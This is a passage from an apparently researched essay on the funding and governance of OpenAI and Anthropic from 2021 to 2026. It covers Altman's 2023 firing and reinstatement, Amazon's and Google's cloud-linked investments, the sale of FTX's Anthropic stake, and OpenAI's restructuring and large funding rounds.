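The 2021 sale took place before the e/acc movement had a name. Andreessen Horowitz had already bought its OpenAI stake when Marc Andreessen published his first long essay in favor of AI, "Why AI Will Save the World", in June 2023 (Meyer, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*). OpenAI therefore could not have chosen the firm because of that essay or his later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

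Andreessen had praised technology for years, most famously in "Why Software Is Eating the World". But hardly anyone with influence was proposing to slow AI down before the open letter of March 2023, so he had little to argue against. Once his firm owned shares in AI companies, a slowdown would also have cost it money, which gave him a financial reason to write what he did. His earlier essays suggest he would have opposed a slowdown anyway.

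Thiel is the only investor whose views were on record from the time of the negotiations, as he gave his Oxford speech in the same month that Founders Fund was negotiating. He had also known Altman for years, and Sequoia had backed Loopt, Altman's first company. Altman had many rich acquaintances he could ask for money, and their opinions about human extinction may not have influenced whether they invested.

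Thrive and Tiger Global took part in the same offer as Andreessen Horowitz, and the employees who sold their shares got the same cash whatever the buyer believed, so the price doesn't suggest a preference for accelerationists. The Information gave a final valuation of roughly $27 billion, slightly below the $29 billion under discussion in January. Mathews gave $29 billion for the completed sale, so the apparent drop may only be a difference between reports.

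OpenAI had begun arranging the sale in the fall of 2022, during its talks with Microsoft. It is not known to have chosen any fund for wanting faster AI, or to have turned one away for worrying about the risks. Altman was not courting accelerationists in public either. In May 2023, a month after the sale, he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen Horowitz still kept its shares. Founders Fund invested in Anthropic in 2026, so it was evidently willing to back a lab whose founders took these fears seriously.

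### The board fires Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology executive. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company hours later.

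The investors could not vote on any of this. Fortune (2023) reported that no investor had a board seat and none of the six directors had a financial stake in OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had once received a seat with its grant, but Microsoft had none despite committing $13 billion.

Microsoft's contract gave it some power. Some major decisions needed approval from the partners who had contributed most of OpenAI's investment money, and in 2019 Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft could therefore block a merger, a payout to partners or a change in the company's structure. But the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the directors had picked as interim leader, warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

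By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary where Altman and his colleagues could work. The board appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, on Sunday, and Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the shares they would lose. Nadella later testified that hiring them was not his preference, but that the worst outcome would have been for them all to join a competitor.

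Thrive worked mostly in private. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, made his first call that Friday to Kushner, who asked how he could help. Beltran writes that the two spoke around the clock for the next five days. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was in its final stages and might have closed the following month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Thrive had not yet sent the money and was pressing ahead, assuming Altman would return.

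Sequoia told Microsoft that it would support efforts to bring Altman and Brockman back. It was also ready to support whatever they did next, including a new company, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*. This gave Altman an alternative to Microsoft, though OpenAI's investors would have lost a lot if he had taken it.

Khosla publicly blamed the board's "religion" of effective altruism for endangering the benefits of AI, and told Bloomberg that there would be a "multi-month legal battle" if D'Angelo refused to give way. Thiel had expressed a similar suspicion in private. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, Thiel warned Altman at a dinner shortly before the firing that half his staff had come to believe Yudkowsky's ideas.

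Khosla's explanation fits only part of the evidence. Lightcap told employees that the firing had nothing to do with OpenAI's safety practices. A year earlier, Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which gave them a reason to distrust Altman whatever they thought about extinction risk. But *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (Mollman, 2023) cites a Bloomberg report that Sutskever and Altman had also disagreed about how fast to sell potentially dangerous technology, so safety may have mattered to at least one of the four.

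### How the investors got their way

Several venture firms considered suing the board. A lawsuit would have been slow, and the 2023 buyers held a claim on profits with "no actual control", as Mathews put it. OpenAI's investors had also agreed in 2019 that its Charter came before their returns.

The staff were a much more immediate problem for the board. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The letter said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

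An employee whose profit units were worth $1 million in April could hope to get about $3 million for them in the sale led by Thrive. If Altman stayed away, the sale would probably collapse, and employees who remained at OpenAI might be unable to sell their units. Those who followed him could expect Microsoft to make up much of the loss. Signing the letter was therefore fairly safe, and became safer as more colleagues signed.

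Money can't explain all of the support for Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. They seem to have done so before Nadella's public offer. The offer made their threat practical, because Microsoft was one of the few employers that could hire the entire company within days.

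Microsoft could also hurt OpenAI by withholding computing power or money, since OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers and had not yet received all of the $13 billion. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a Forbes report that other investors wanted Microsoft to threaten to withhold computing power. Microsoft isn't known to have made that threat, but the directors could see how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

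The venture funds were in a weaker position than Microsoft. If the team moved to Microsoft, the funds would be left with shares in a company that had lost its staff. They needed Altman back at OpenAI, while Microsoft could accept either outcome because it would get the researchers if they left. Thrive's planned purchase gave employees a reason to want Altman back, but only because they could credibly threaten to leave.

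On Monday Sutskever apologized for his part in the firing. The next day Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates for a new board. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

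Nadella also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's advice. The outcome partly supports the second claim. Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, joined the board even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought he was too risky a choice. D'Angelo kept his seat, although Microsoft had reportedly wanted all of the old directors to resign. Altman returned as chief executive that Tuesday night without a seat on the board.

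Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that Thrive's share purchase was soon set to proceed again. Microsoft received a board observer seat.

The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the result a "resounding victory" for effective accelerationists. They had reason to be pleased, and Khosla said the company was much better off than it had been a month earlier. But Microsoft and Thrive had done more than Khosla to bring Altman back, and both had strong commercial reasons to. Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund, the two firms with the best-known critics of AI safety, played no prominent part in the five days.

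## Anthropic turns to cloud companies and venture funds, 2022 to 2024

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, about seven months after it had invested $500 million in Anthropic's Series B, which was most of the round. Anthropic kept the money. The managers of the bankrupt estate took over the shares, which FTX had bought through a subsidiary named Clifton Bay, according to the crypto news site Unchained.

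Anthropic did lose further investment it might have expected from Bankman-Fried, since early investors often buy more shares in later rounds to limit their dilution. He was the only backer with a declared concern about AI risk who had put in hundreds of millions of dollars at once. Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, his colleagues and fellow investors, could not invest more either.

The collapse also left Anthropic with a large shareholder that needed to sell. The Financial Times reported in *Google invests $300mn in artificial intelligence start-up Anthropic* that the estate had flagged its stake as an asset that might help repay creditors. Investors could now wait to buy Anthropic shares from the estate, and the company would receive none of that money.

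### A plan to raise $5 billion

By the spring of 2023, Anthropic wanted to raise far more than FTX had invested. Its Series C presentation, which leaked that April, outlined plans to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. The plans included spending $1 billion on its next model, provisionally called Claude-Next.

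Anthropic estimated that training Claude-Next would take about 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used about twice as many for GPT-4, which came out the month before the leak, so the plan would have brought Anthropic roughly level with OpenAI, at least in computing. Press coverage described the figure as several orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the day, which was probably wrong.

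Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A conventional investor could read this as a reason to buy early, but it was bad news for anyone who had backed Anthropic in the hope of slowing a race.

Costs kept rising after that. In April 2024 Dario Amodei said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission.

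Dustin Moskovitz was by far the richest safety-motivated backer left. His fortune was about $10 billion in early 2023, mostly in shares of Facebook's parent company, Meta, and of Asana, the software company he ran. Jaan Tallinn had much less, since Forbes.kz credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire. The table compares Anthropic's needs with a $10 billion fortune.

| What Anthropic needed or raised | Amount | Part of a $10 billion fortune |
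|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | 1% |
| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | 6% |
| Spending on Claude-Next over 18 months | $1 billion | 10% |
| Fundraising target for two years, 2023 | $5 billion | 50% |
| Amazon's two commitments, 2023 and 2024 | $8 billion | 80% |
| One model in 2025 or 2026, by Amodei's estimate | $5 billion to $10 billion | 50% to 100% |

By the spring of 2023, when Anthropic set its $5 billion fundraising target, safety-motivated backers could no longer fund the company on their own. To meet the target alone, Moskovitz would have had to sell half his assets, and selling that many shares tends to push down their price. He and Cari Tuna were also giving away several hundred million dollars a year through Open Philanthropy, much of it to causes unrelated to AI.

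Moskovitz could still have afforded the Series C, since $450 million was less than a twentieth of his fortune. He is not known to have offered the money, and Anthropic is not known to have asked for it. But one more round from him would have postponed the problem by only a year or so.

### Google's first investment

Google was the first large company to invest. On February 3, 2023, it announced a cloud partnership with Anthropic, and the Financial Times reported that Google had paid about $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. The companies had agreed the deal in late 2022, according to ETCentric's *Google's Investment in Anthropic Heats Up the AI Arms Race* (2023). Anthropic may have been replacing FTX, a backer that failed around that time, or it may already have been looking for a supplier of computing.

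The reported figures are not quite consistent. Paying $300 million for 10% implies a valuation of $3 billion, below the roughly $3.7 billion implied by FTX's stake. The New York Times gave a valuation of roughly $5 billion, according to Mollman's *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (2023). If the $3 billion figure is right, Google got a better price than FTX had, which would not be surprising because FTX, Anthropic's main investor, had just gone bankrupt. But the 10% stake may also reflect money that Google added later, since the FTC report puts its early 2023 investment at $550 million.

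Google's cloud division, run by Thomas Kurian, made the investment to catch up with Microsoft, whose work with OpenAI had given it a lead in selling AI to businesses. The division was courting other AI companies, including Cohere and C3, for the same reason. Three people familiar with the terms told the Financial Times that Anthropic had to spend the money on Google's cloud, The Fly reported. Google planned to build large clusters of chips for Anthropic, according to MediaPost's *Google Partners With AI Company Anthropic, Reportedly Makes Financial Investment*.

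Amodei described the deal in similarly practical terms, saying Google would provide "the cloud infrastructure performance and scale we need" as Anthropic offered its systems to more people. Nobody involved seems to have claimed that Google's opinion of AI risk influenced the deal.

### Spark Capital's round and its board seat

Anthropic announced its $450 million Series C in May 2023. Spark Capital led the round, and the other named investors were Google, Salesforce Ventures, Zoom Ventures and Sound Ventures, a firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher. Gunderson Dettmer, Spark's law firm, also lists Menlo Ventures in *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023). Anthropic named none of its original backers, but some may have been among the unnamed "others" it mentioned.

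Amodei said he was "thrilled that these leading investors and technology companies are supporting Anthropic's mission", almost the same words he had used about the Series A investors two years earlier.

Board seats did not match the size of investors' stakes. Spark's partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board, although Spark had apparently invested only $75 million, or about 1.5% of the company at a $5 billion valuation. FTX had bought a stake about nine times as large without getting a director, and Google had no director either.

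The lead investor in a venture round usually expects a board seat, and Spark had no cloud business or AI lab whose interests might clash with Anthropic's. Anthropic also needed more venture money, so it had good reason to treat its first large venture firm well. The board seat therefore doesn't show that Anthropic trusted Spark's views on AI more than Bankman-Fried's.

Anthropic was already preparing to limit the power of such a seat. In the same announcement, it said that it had been refining its governance and that its investors supported this. Later in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually elect most of the directors, so Spark and the other investors would probably never control the board.

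### Amazon, Google again and Menlo Ventures

Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, nearly six times what the company had raised in its first two rounds. Amazon first invested $1.25 billion, according to the company database Kando, and paid the rest by the end of March 2024. Google agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion more.

Menlo Ventures became a much larger investor in early 2024, when it led a deal that press reports put at $750 million. CryptoRank listed Anthropic's valuation at the time as $18.4 billion, almost four times its Series C valuation from the previous May.

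| Announced or reported | Main investor | Amount | What the investor got |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google | About $300 million | Non-voting stake and a cloud customer |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital (lead) | $450 million | Shares and a board seat for Spark |
| August 2023 | SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company | $100 million | Shares |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | Convertible notes and a cloud customer |
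| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | Non-voting stake and a cloud customer |
| Early 2024 | Menlo Ventures (lead) | $750 million | Shares |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion more | Convertible notes and a cloud customer |

Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic $10.55 billion by the end of 2024, according to the FTC report. That is about eight times the total of the Spark, SK Telecom and Menlo deals. Amazon paid about $1.3 billion of its second $4 billion by the end of 2024 and the rest during 2025.

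### How the cloud companies invested, and how the money came back

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Alder, the invented company, might borrow $10 million from a cloud company through notes that convert at $5 a share. If Alder later sells shares to other investors at $10 each, the cloud company can exchange its notes for 2 million shares worth $20 million. If Alder fails before the notes convert, the cloud company is a creditor, and creditors normally get paid before shareholders.

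Now suppose Alder has promised to spend $8 million of the loan on renting the same company's computers. Providing them costs the cloud company $5 million, so its real outlay is $7 million, including the $2 million Alder spends elsewhere. In return it holds notes with a face value of $10 million. It can also report $8 million in new sales, and if Alder fails, it can rent the computers to someone else.

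The FTC staff call this "circular spending". They cite reports that Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud and at least $4 billion on Amazon's, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's second investment. These commitments total at least $7 billion, compared with $6.55 billion for the matching investments. Anthropic may have promised Google more than Google had promised to invest.

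The arrangement was less bad for Anthropic than it looks from those numbers. Anthropic would have needed the computers anyway, and it could spread the payments over several years. The FTC staff also found that some cloud companies gave their AI partners much larger discounts than some of those they advertised to the public. But $1 billion from Amazon was less useful to Anthropic than $1 billion from Spark, because it could spend Spark's money on salaries or on any supplier's chips.

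One cloud company has said publicly that the team deciding on its investment was separate from the team negotiating computing commitments. Internal documents cast doubt on how separate the two deals were. The first reason one company listed for its partnership was the chance to secure a large cloud commitment. According to another document, the risk was limited because the company could resell the hardware or use it internally if its AI partner ran out of money.

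Press reports say Amazon and Google both held non-voting stakes in Anthropic, and when Amazon's notes began to convert in early 2025, they became non-voting preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of ordinary shares if a company is sold or wound up. Even without voting rights, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, from a new funding round and the conversion of more notes, according to Fortune (2026).

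The restriction may have suited Amazon and Google as well as Anthropic. The FTC began studying these partnerships in January 2024, and a large voting stake would have made it easier for regulators to argue that a cloud company controlled its partner.

But a supplier can have influence without votes. The FTC staff found that at least one AI developer had to put new models on its partner's cloud by the time it released them itself. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers, and contracts also provided for sharing engineers, research and financial data. The staff removed names from much of this evidence and also studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, so it is often impossible to tell which terms applied to Anthropic.

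None of the published terms would have stopped Anthropic from holding back a dangerous model, but its spending commitments put indirect pressure on it to release models. A company that owes billions of dollars for computing has to earn the money or raise it, and both are harder without a new product to sell. Anthropic could keep Claude private for months in 2022, when it had few customers or creditors to disappoint, but a similar delay would have been much more expensive by the end of 2024.

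Anthropic had two large cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, while Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. If Amazon had threatened to withhold computing capacity, Anthropic could have tried to move more of its work to Google, although switching would have taken time and might have broken spending commitments. Having two competing suppliers probably protected Anthropic's independence better than relying on one that shared its opinions would have.

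### The sale of FTX's shares

FTX's managers first tried to sell the Anthropic shares in the summer of 2023. The attempt failed in June after buyers' checks on the company dragged on, according to FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale*. The delay turned out to help FTX's customers, who were waiting for their money. If Google's stake and the Series C had diluted FTX's original 13.56% to about 11%, the shares would have been worth roughly $550 million at the Series C valuation.

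The estate tried again in early 2024 with the investment bank Perella Weinberg. By then further dilution had reduced the stake to about 7.8%, but Anthropic's valuation had risen much faster than the stake had shrunk. In March the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its holding, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*.

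ATIC Third International Investment Company, wholly owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, bought $500 million worth, more than half of the shares on offer. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had started his career, paid $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity paid $50 million. Smaller buyers paid the remaining $234 million. Binance (2024) names the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, as one of them.

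At $30 a share, Anthropic was worth about $17 billion, about 8% less than the $18.4 billion valuation. That is a modest discount for a large block of non-voting shares sold by an owner that everyone knew had to sell. The price therefore doesn't suggest that the estate turned down higher bids to get particular buyers.

The estate sold the rest, about 15 million shares, around the beginning of June 2024 for roughly $450 million, again at about $30 a share. The venture firm G Squared was the largest buyer. In all, the estate got about $1.3 billion for shares that had cost FTX $500 million.

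None of the best-known buyers had a record of funding work on AI risk. Keeping this block of shares with safety-motivated investors would have required $1.3 billion, more than ten times what Tallinn and the other Series A investors had put in together. None of that $1.3 billion would have gone to Anthropic.

### Why Abu Dhabi could buy and Saudi Arabia could not

Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers before the March deal, CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources. One source said Anthropic's executives had cited national security, according to The Block's summary of the CNBC report. The CNBC reporter, Kate Rooney, named the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, in a post on X.

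Some later articles confused the story. The Block's report on the completed deal said that FTX had excluded the Saudis, but Anthropic more likely made that decision. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei had the right to challenge buyers, although they took no part in the fundraising. FinanceFeeds' headline said that investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Abu Dhabi, were barred too, but the article named Mubadala as a possible buyer.

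Anthropic has never publicly explained why it treated Saudi money as a danger but not money from the UAE. Cryptonews' *Saudi Investors Barred from FTX’s Anthropic Stake Sale Over National Security Concerns* pointed out that Saudi Arabia had been building closer ties with China. The UAE also had ties with China. Its leading AI company, G42, had worked with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and American officials had spent months pressing it to stop.

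But Abu Dhabi had gone further to satisfy Washington. G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it that April. Mubadala also owned most of GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that supplies the US military. Executives who worried about how American officials would react could reasonably think Mubadala was the safer choice.

Money may have mattered more than votes or human rights in the Amodeis' decision to block Saudi investment but not Mubadala's. A Saudi fund would have had no votes either. Human rights were not the stated reason for refusing Saudi money, and both countries are authoritarian. Mubadala was paying for 57% of the March sale, and if the Amodeis had blocked it too, the estate would have had to find other buyers for $500 million of shares or accept a lower price. FTX's creditors might then have gone to court. By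 2025, when Amodei defended seeking Gulf investment in a memo to staff, Anthropic needed the money for itself.

The Saudi exclusion is still one of the few known cases in which Anthropic turned an investor away on principle. It is fairly weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up for its principles, because the shares belonged to FTX and refusing a buyer cost Anthropic nothing. It is also unclear whether the FTX estate lost a better price, since no written Saudi offer has become public. The stated objection concerned which government would own part of Anthropic, and the Saudis' views on how fast AI should develop do not seem to have come up.

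## OpenAI's restructuring and its largest rounds, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI first sold shares in 2019, investors had to accept a cap on their profits and a nonprofit board that they could not vote out. By 2024 investors were setting conditions, because the board had fired Sam Altman without consulting them and OpenAI needed far more money than before. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's structure. The lawyers had a reason to stress this problem, since they were defending a plan to change the structure, and the press had described the October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI found enough investors by promising them that it would restructure.

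### Thrive's round and its two-year deadline

On October 2, 2024, OpenAI announced in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) that it had raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital, which had worked to bring Altman back the year before, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it led the round. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* (O'Brien, 2024) lists the other backers as Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank, Khosla Ventures, Altimeter Capital, Fidelity, ARK Invest, Tiger Global and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund for AI investments.

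OpenAI did not disclose how much each investor contributed. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that Thrive invested $1.3 billion and Microsoft about $750 million. If that is right, Thrive provided about a fifth of the money, and Khosla Ventures, the only known accelerationist firm in the round, was one of eight investors that together provided most of the rest.

The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish restructuring within two years, by October 2026, according to Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*. This gave them much more power than a vote would have, because a lab can't easily return $6.6 billion that it has already spent on chips and salaries.

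### The request not to fund rivals

During the same talks, OpenAI asked its investors not to invest in five other companies. *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) lists them as Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, Ilya Sutskever's new lab Safe Superintelligence, and two AI search firms, Perplexity and Glean. According to a summary by OODA Loop, three people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had made clear it expected an exclusive arrangement.

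The request was not legally binding and did not cover investments that the funds had already made. A person with direct knowledge told The Information that OpenAI would not punish anyone who later backed a competitor. One investor who had put in a large sum said OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from doing so. Most venture firms avoid funding direct competitors of companies they have already invested in, so it was fairly ordinary for a start-up to want this kind of loyalty, but Hu and colleagues thought the written list of competitors was unusual.

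OpenAI seems to have chosen the companies because they competed with it, not because of their views on safety. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both present safety as their reason for existing, but Perplexity and Glean sold search tools and were not prominent in the debate over AI risk. The request would have ruled out an accelerationist who planned to buy xAI shares, but it could have allowed an investor who was terrified of AI and stayed out of Anthropic. It is good evidence that OpenAI selected investors for loyalty, but not that OpenAI asked about their beliefs.

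Musk's lawyers argued in court that OpenAI and its backers had agreed to boycott xAI. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that the lawyers had provided "no direct evidence" of such an agreement, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI did not insist for long that its investors avoid rival labs. Its largest investor in 2026 was Amazon, which had already committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and several of OpenAI's financial backers held shares in both labs.

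### SoftBank's $40 billion

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group run by Masayoshi Son, agreed on March 31, 2025 to lead a much larger round that valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money and $300 billion after it. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives two possible totals for the round.

| Payment | If OpenAI restructured in time | If it did not |
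|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| December 2025 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $20 billion |

OpenAI had until the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances, to complete what SoftBank called a recapitalization of its "economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits. At OpenAI, investors and staff came first, up to their caps, and the nonprofit received the rest. SoftBank wanted uncapped preferred shares instead.

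Missing the deadline would have put the earlier round at risk too. PYMNTS estimated that roughly $19 billion of equity depended on the restructuring and reported that part of it might turn into debt. OpenAI would then have owed investors cash that it wanted to spend on data centers.

The cap had also become a more serious obstacle than in 2019, because newer investors had much lower caps than the first ones. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion after the 2024 round to $260 billion before SoftBank's, and from $300 billion after SoftBank's to $730 billion before the next. At those valuations, a stake bought in October 2024 was worth about four times its cost by March 2026, ignoring any shares OpenAI issued to staff and others in between. By November 2026 it was worth nearly six times as much as it cost. An investor with a hypothetical cap of five times their investment would have stopped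 gaining after about two years.

SoftBank came closer than Thrive to declaring a view on AI. It said in its announcement that its mission was to realize "Artificial Super Intelligence" for the advancement of humanity, and that OpenAI was the partner closest to AGI. But SoftBank did not say that slowing down for safety does harm, and its conditions concerned how OpenAI would divide its profits, not the speed of research.

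In February 2025 OpenAI's board unanimously rejected a $97.4 billion bid from Musk and other investors. The directors had several reasons to refuse that were unrelated to Musk's opinions about AI. He was suing the company and owned a competitor, and a few weeks later SoftBank valued OpenAI at more than two and a half times the bid.

SoftBank completed its $30 billion investment in OpenAI on December 26, 2025. Co-investors contributed another $11 billion, bringing the round to $41 billion, slightly more than planned. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) described the co-investors' part as oversubscribed and put SoftBank's stake at about 11%.

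### What the recapitalization changed

OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended both the nonprofit's control and the profit cap. Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block it. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge, but the company still planned to abolish the cap. SoftBank's chief financial officer told analysts that the revised plan made no real difference to SoftBank, which suggests that SoftBank cared more about the cap than about who appointed the board.

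The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The operating business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, values the foundation's 26% stake at $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Microsoft held about 27% after investing $13.5 billion. Employees and other investors held the rest.

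| Holder | Part of OpenAI Group | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | $235 billion |

The foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later, takes effect only if OpenAI's valuation rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. In other decisions they must weigh it against shareholders' interests, whereas under the old agreement the mission came before any duty to make a profit. Fortune (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".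 The effect of these powers depends on who holds them, and nearly the same directors sat on both boards when the new structure began. For the foundation to overrule the company then, most of those directors would have had to reverse their own decisions.

Microsoft also had to agree, because its contracts from 2019 limited how OpenAI could raise capital. The new agreement lifted that limit, which allowed OpenAI to raise the much larger rounds that followed.

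Critics focused on the cap. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the nonprofit had already been entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's future cash flows and had given most of them up for a 26% stake, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Mowshowitz agreed that most of the money OpenAI might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

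Whether the foundation lost by the exchange depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old caps would have given investors and staff the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit everything after that. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and $130 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the warrant was worth. The two rules give equal amounts at about $1.35 trillion. The foundation got a large and much more certain sum, but gave up most of its claim on the profits if AGI transforms the economy, which is the outcome OpenAI's founders designed the cap for.

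The regulators and protesters got the nonprofit a better price. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the nonprofit was rumored to receive $30 billion under the first plan, less than a quarter of what it received.

### $122 billion from three companies and a crowd

Four months after the restructuring, in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By the time the round closed on March 31, other investors had brought the total to $122 billion, and OpenAI was valued at $852 billion including the new money.

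OpenAI (2026) named six co-leads for the largest funding round in its history: SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz, MGX, D. E. Shaw Ventures, the private equity firm TPG, and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price. Andreessen Horowitz, which had bought its first OpenAI shares from employees, was now co-leading a round. Five of the six led only the last part, which was about $10 billion according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). A lead investor usually negotiates the price, but OpenAI had announced the price a month earlier.

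Microsoft also invested an undisclosed amount, as did more than twenty institutions, including Sequoia, Thrive, Fidelity, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the University of California's investment office. Individuals invested over $3 billion through their banks. With so many investors buying at about the same price, it seems unlikely that they were selected for their beliefs. But OpenAI's language had moved toward the accelerationists'. It titled the announcement "OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI" and argued that the fastest way to spread AI's benefits was to give people access to it early.

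Amazon's and Nvidia's investments came with business deals. OpenAI signed a partnership with Amazon and arranged to get new computing capacity from Nvidia. Some of the money would therefore return to the investors as sales, as it had in Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google. Amazon would pay $35 billion of its $50 billion only if OpenAI listed its shares or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The investors of 2024 and 2025 had also set conditions, which they used to get rid of the cap.

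Later reports are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had not listed by October 2026, yet IT之家's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information, says Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by then. OpenAI may have reached the milestone, Amazon may have waived the condition, or the summary may have confused a promise with a payment.

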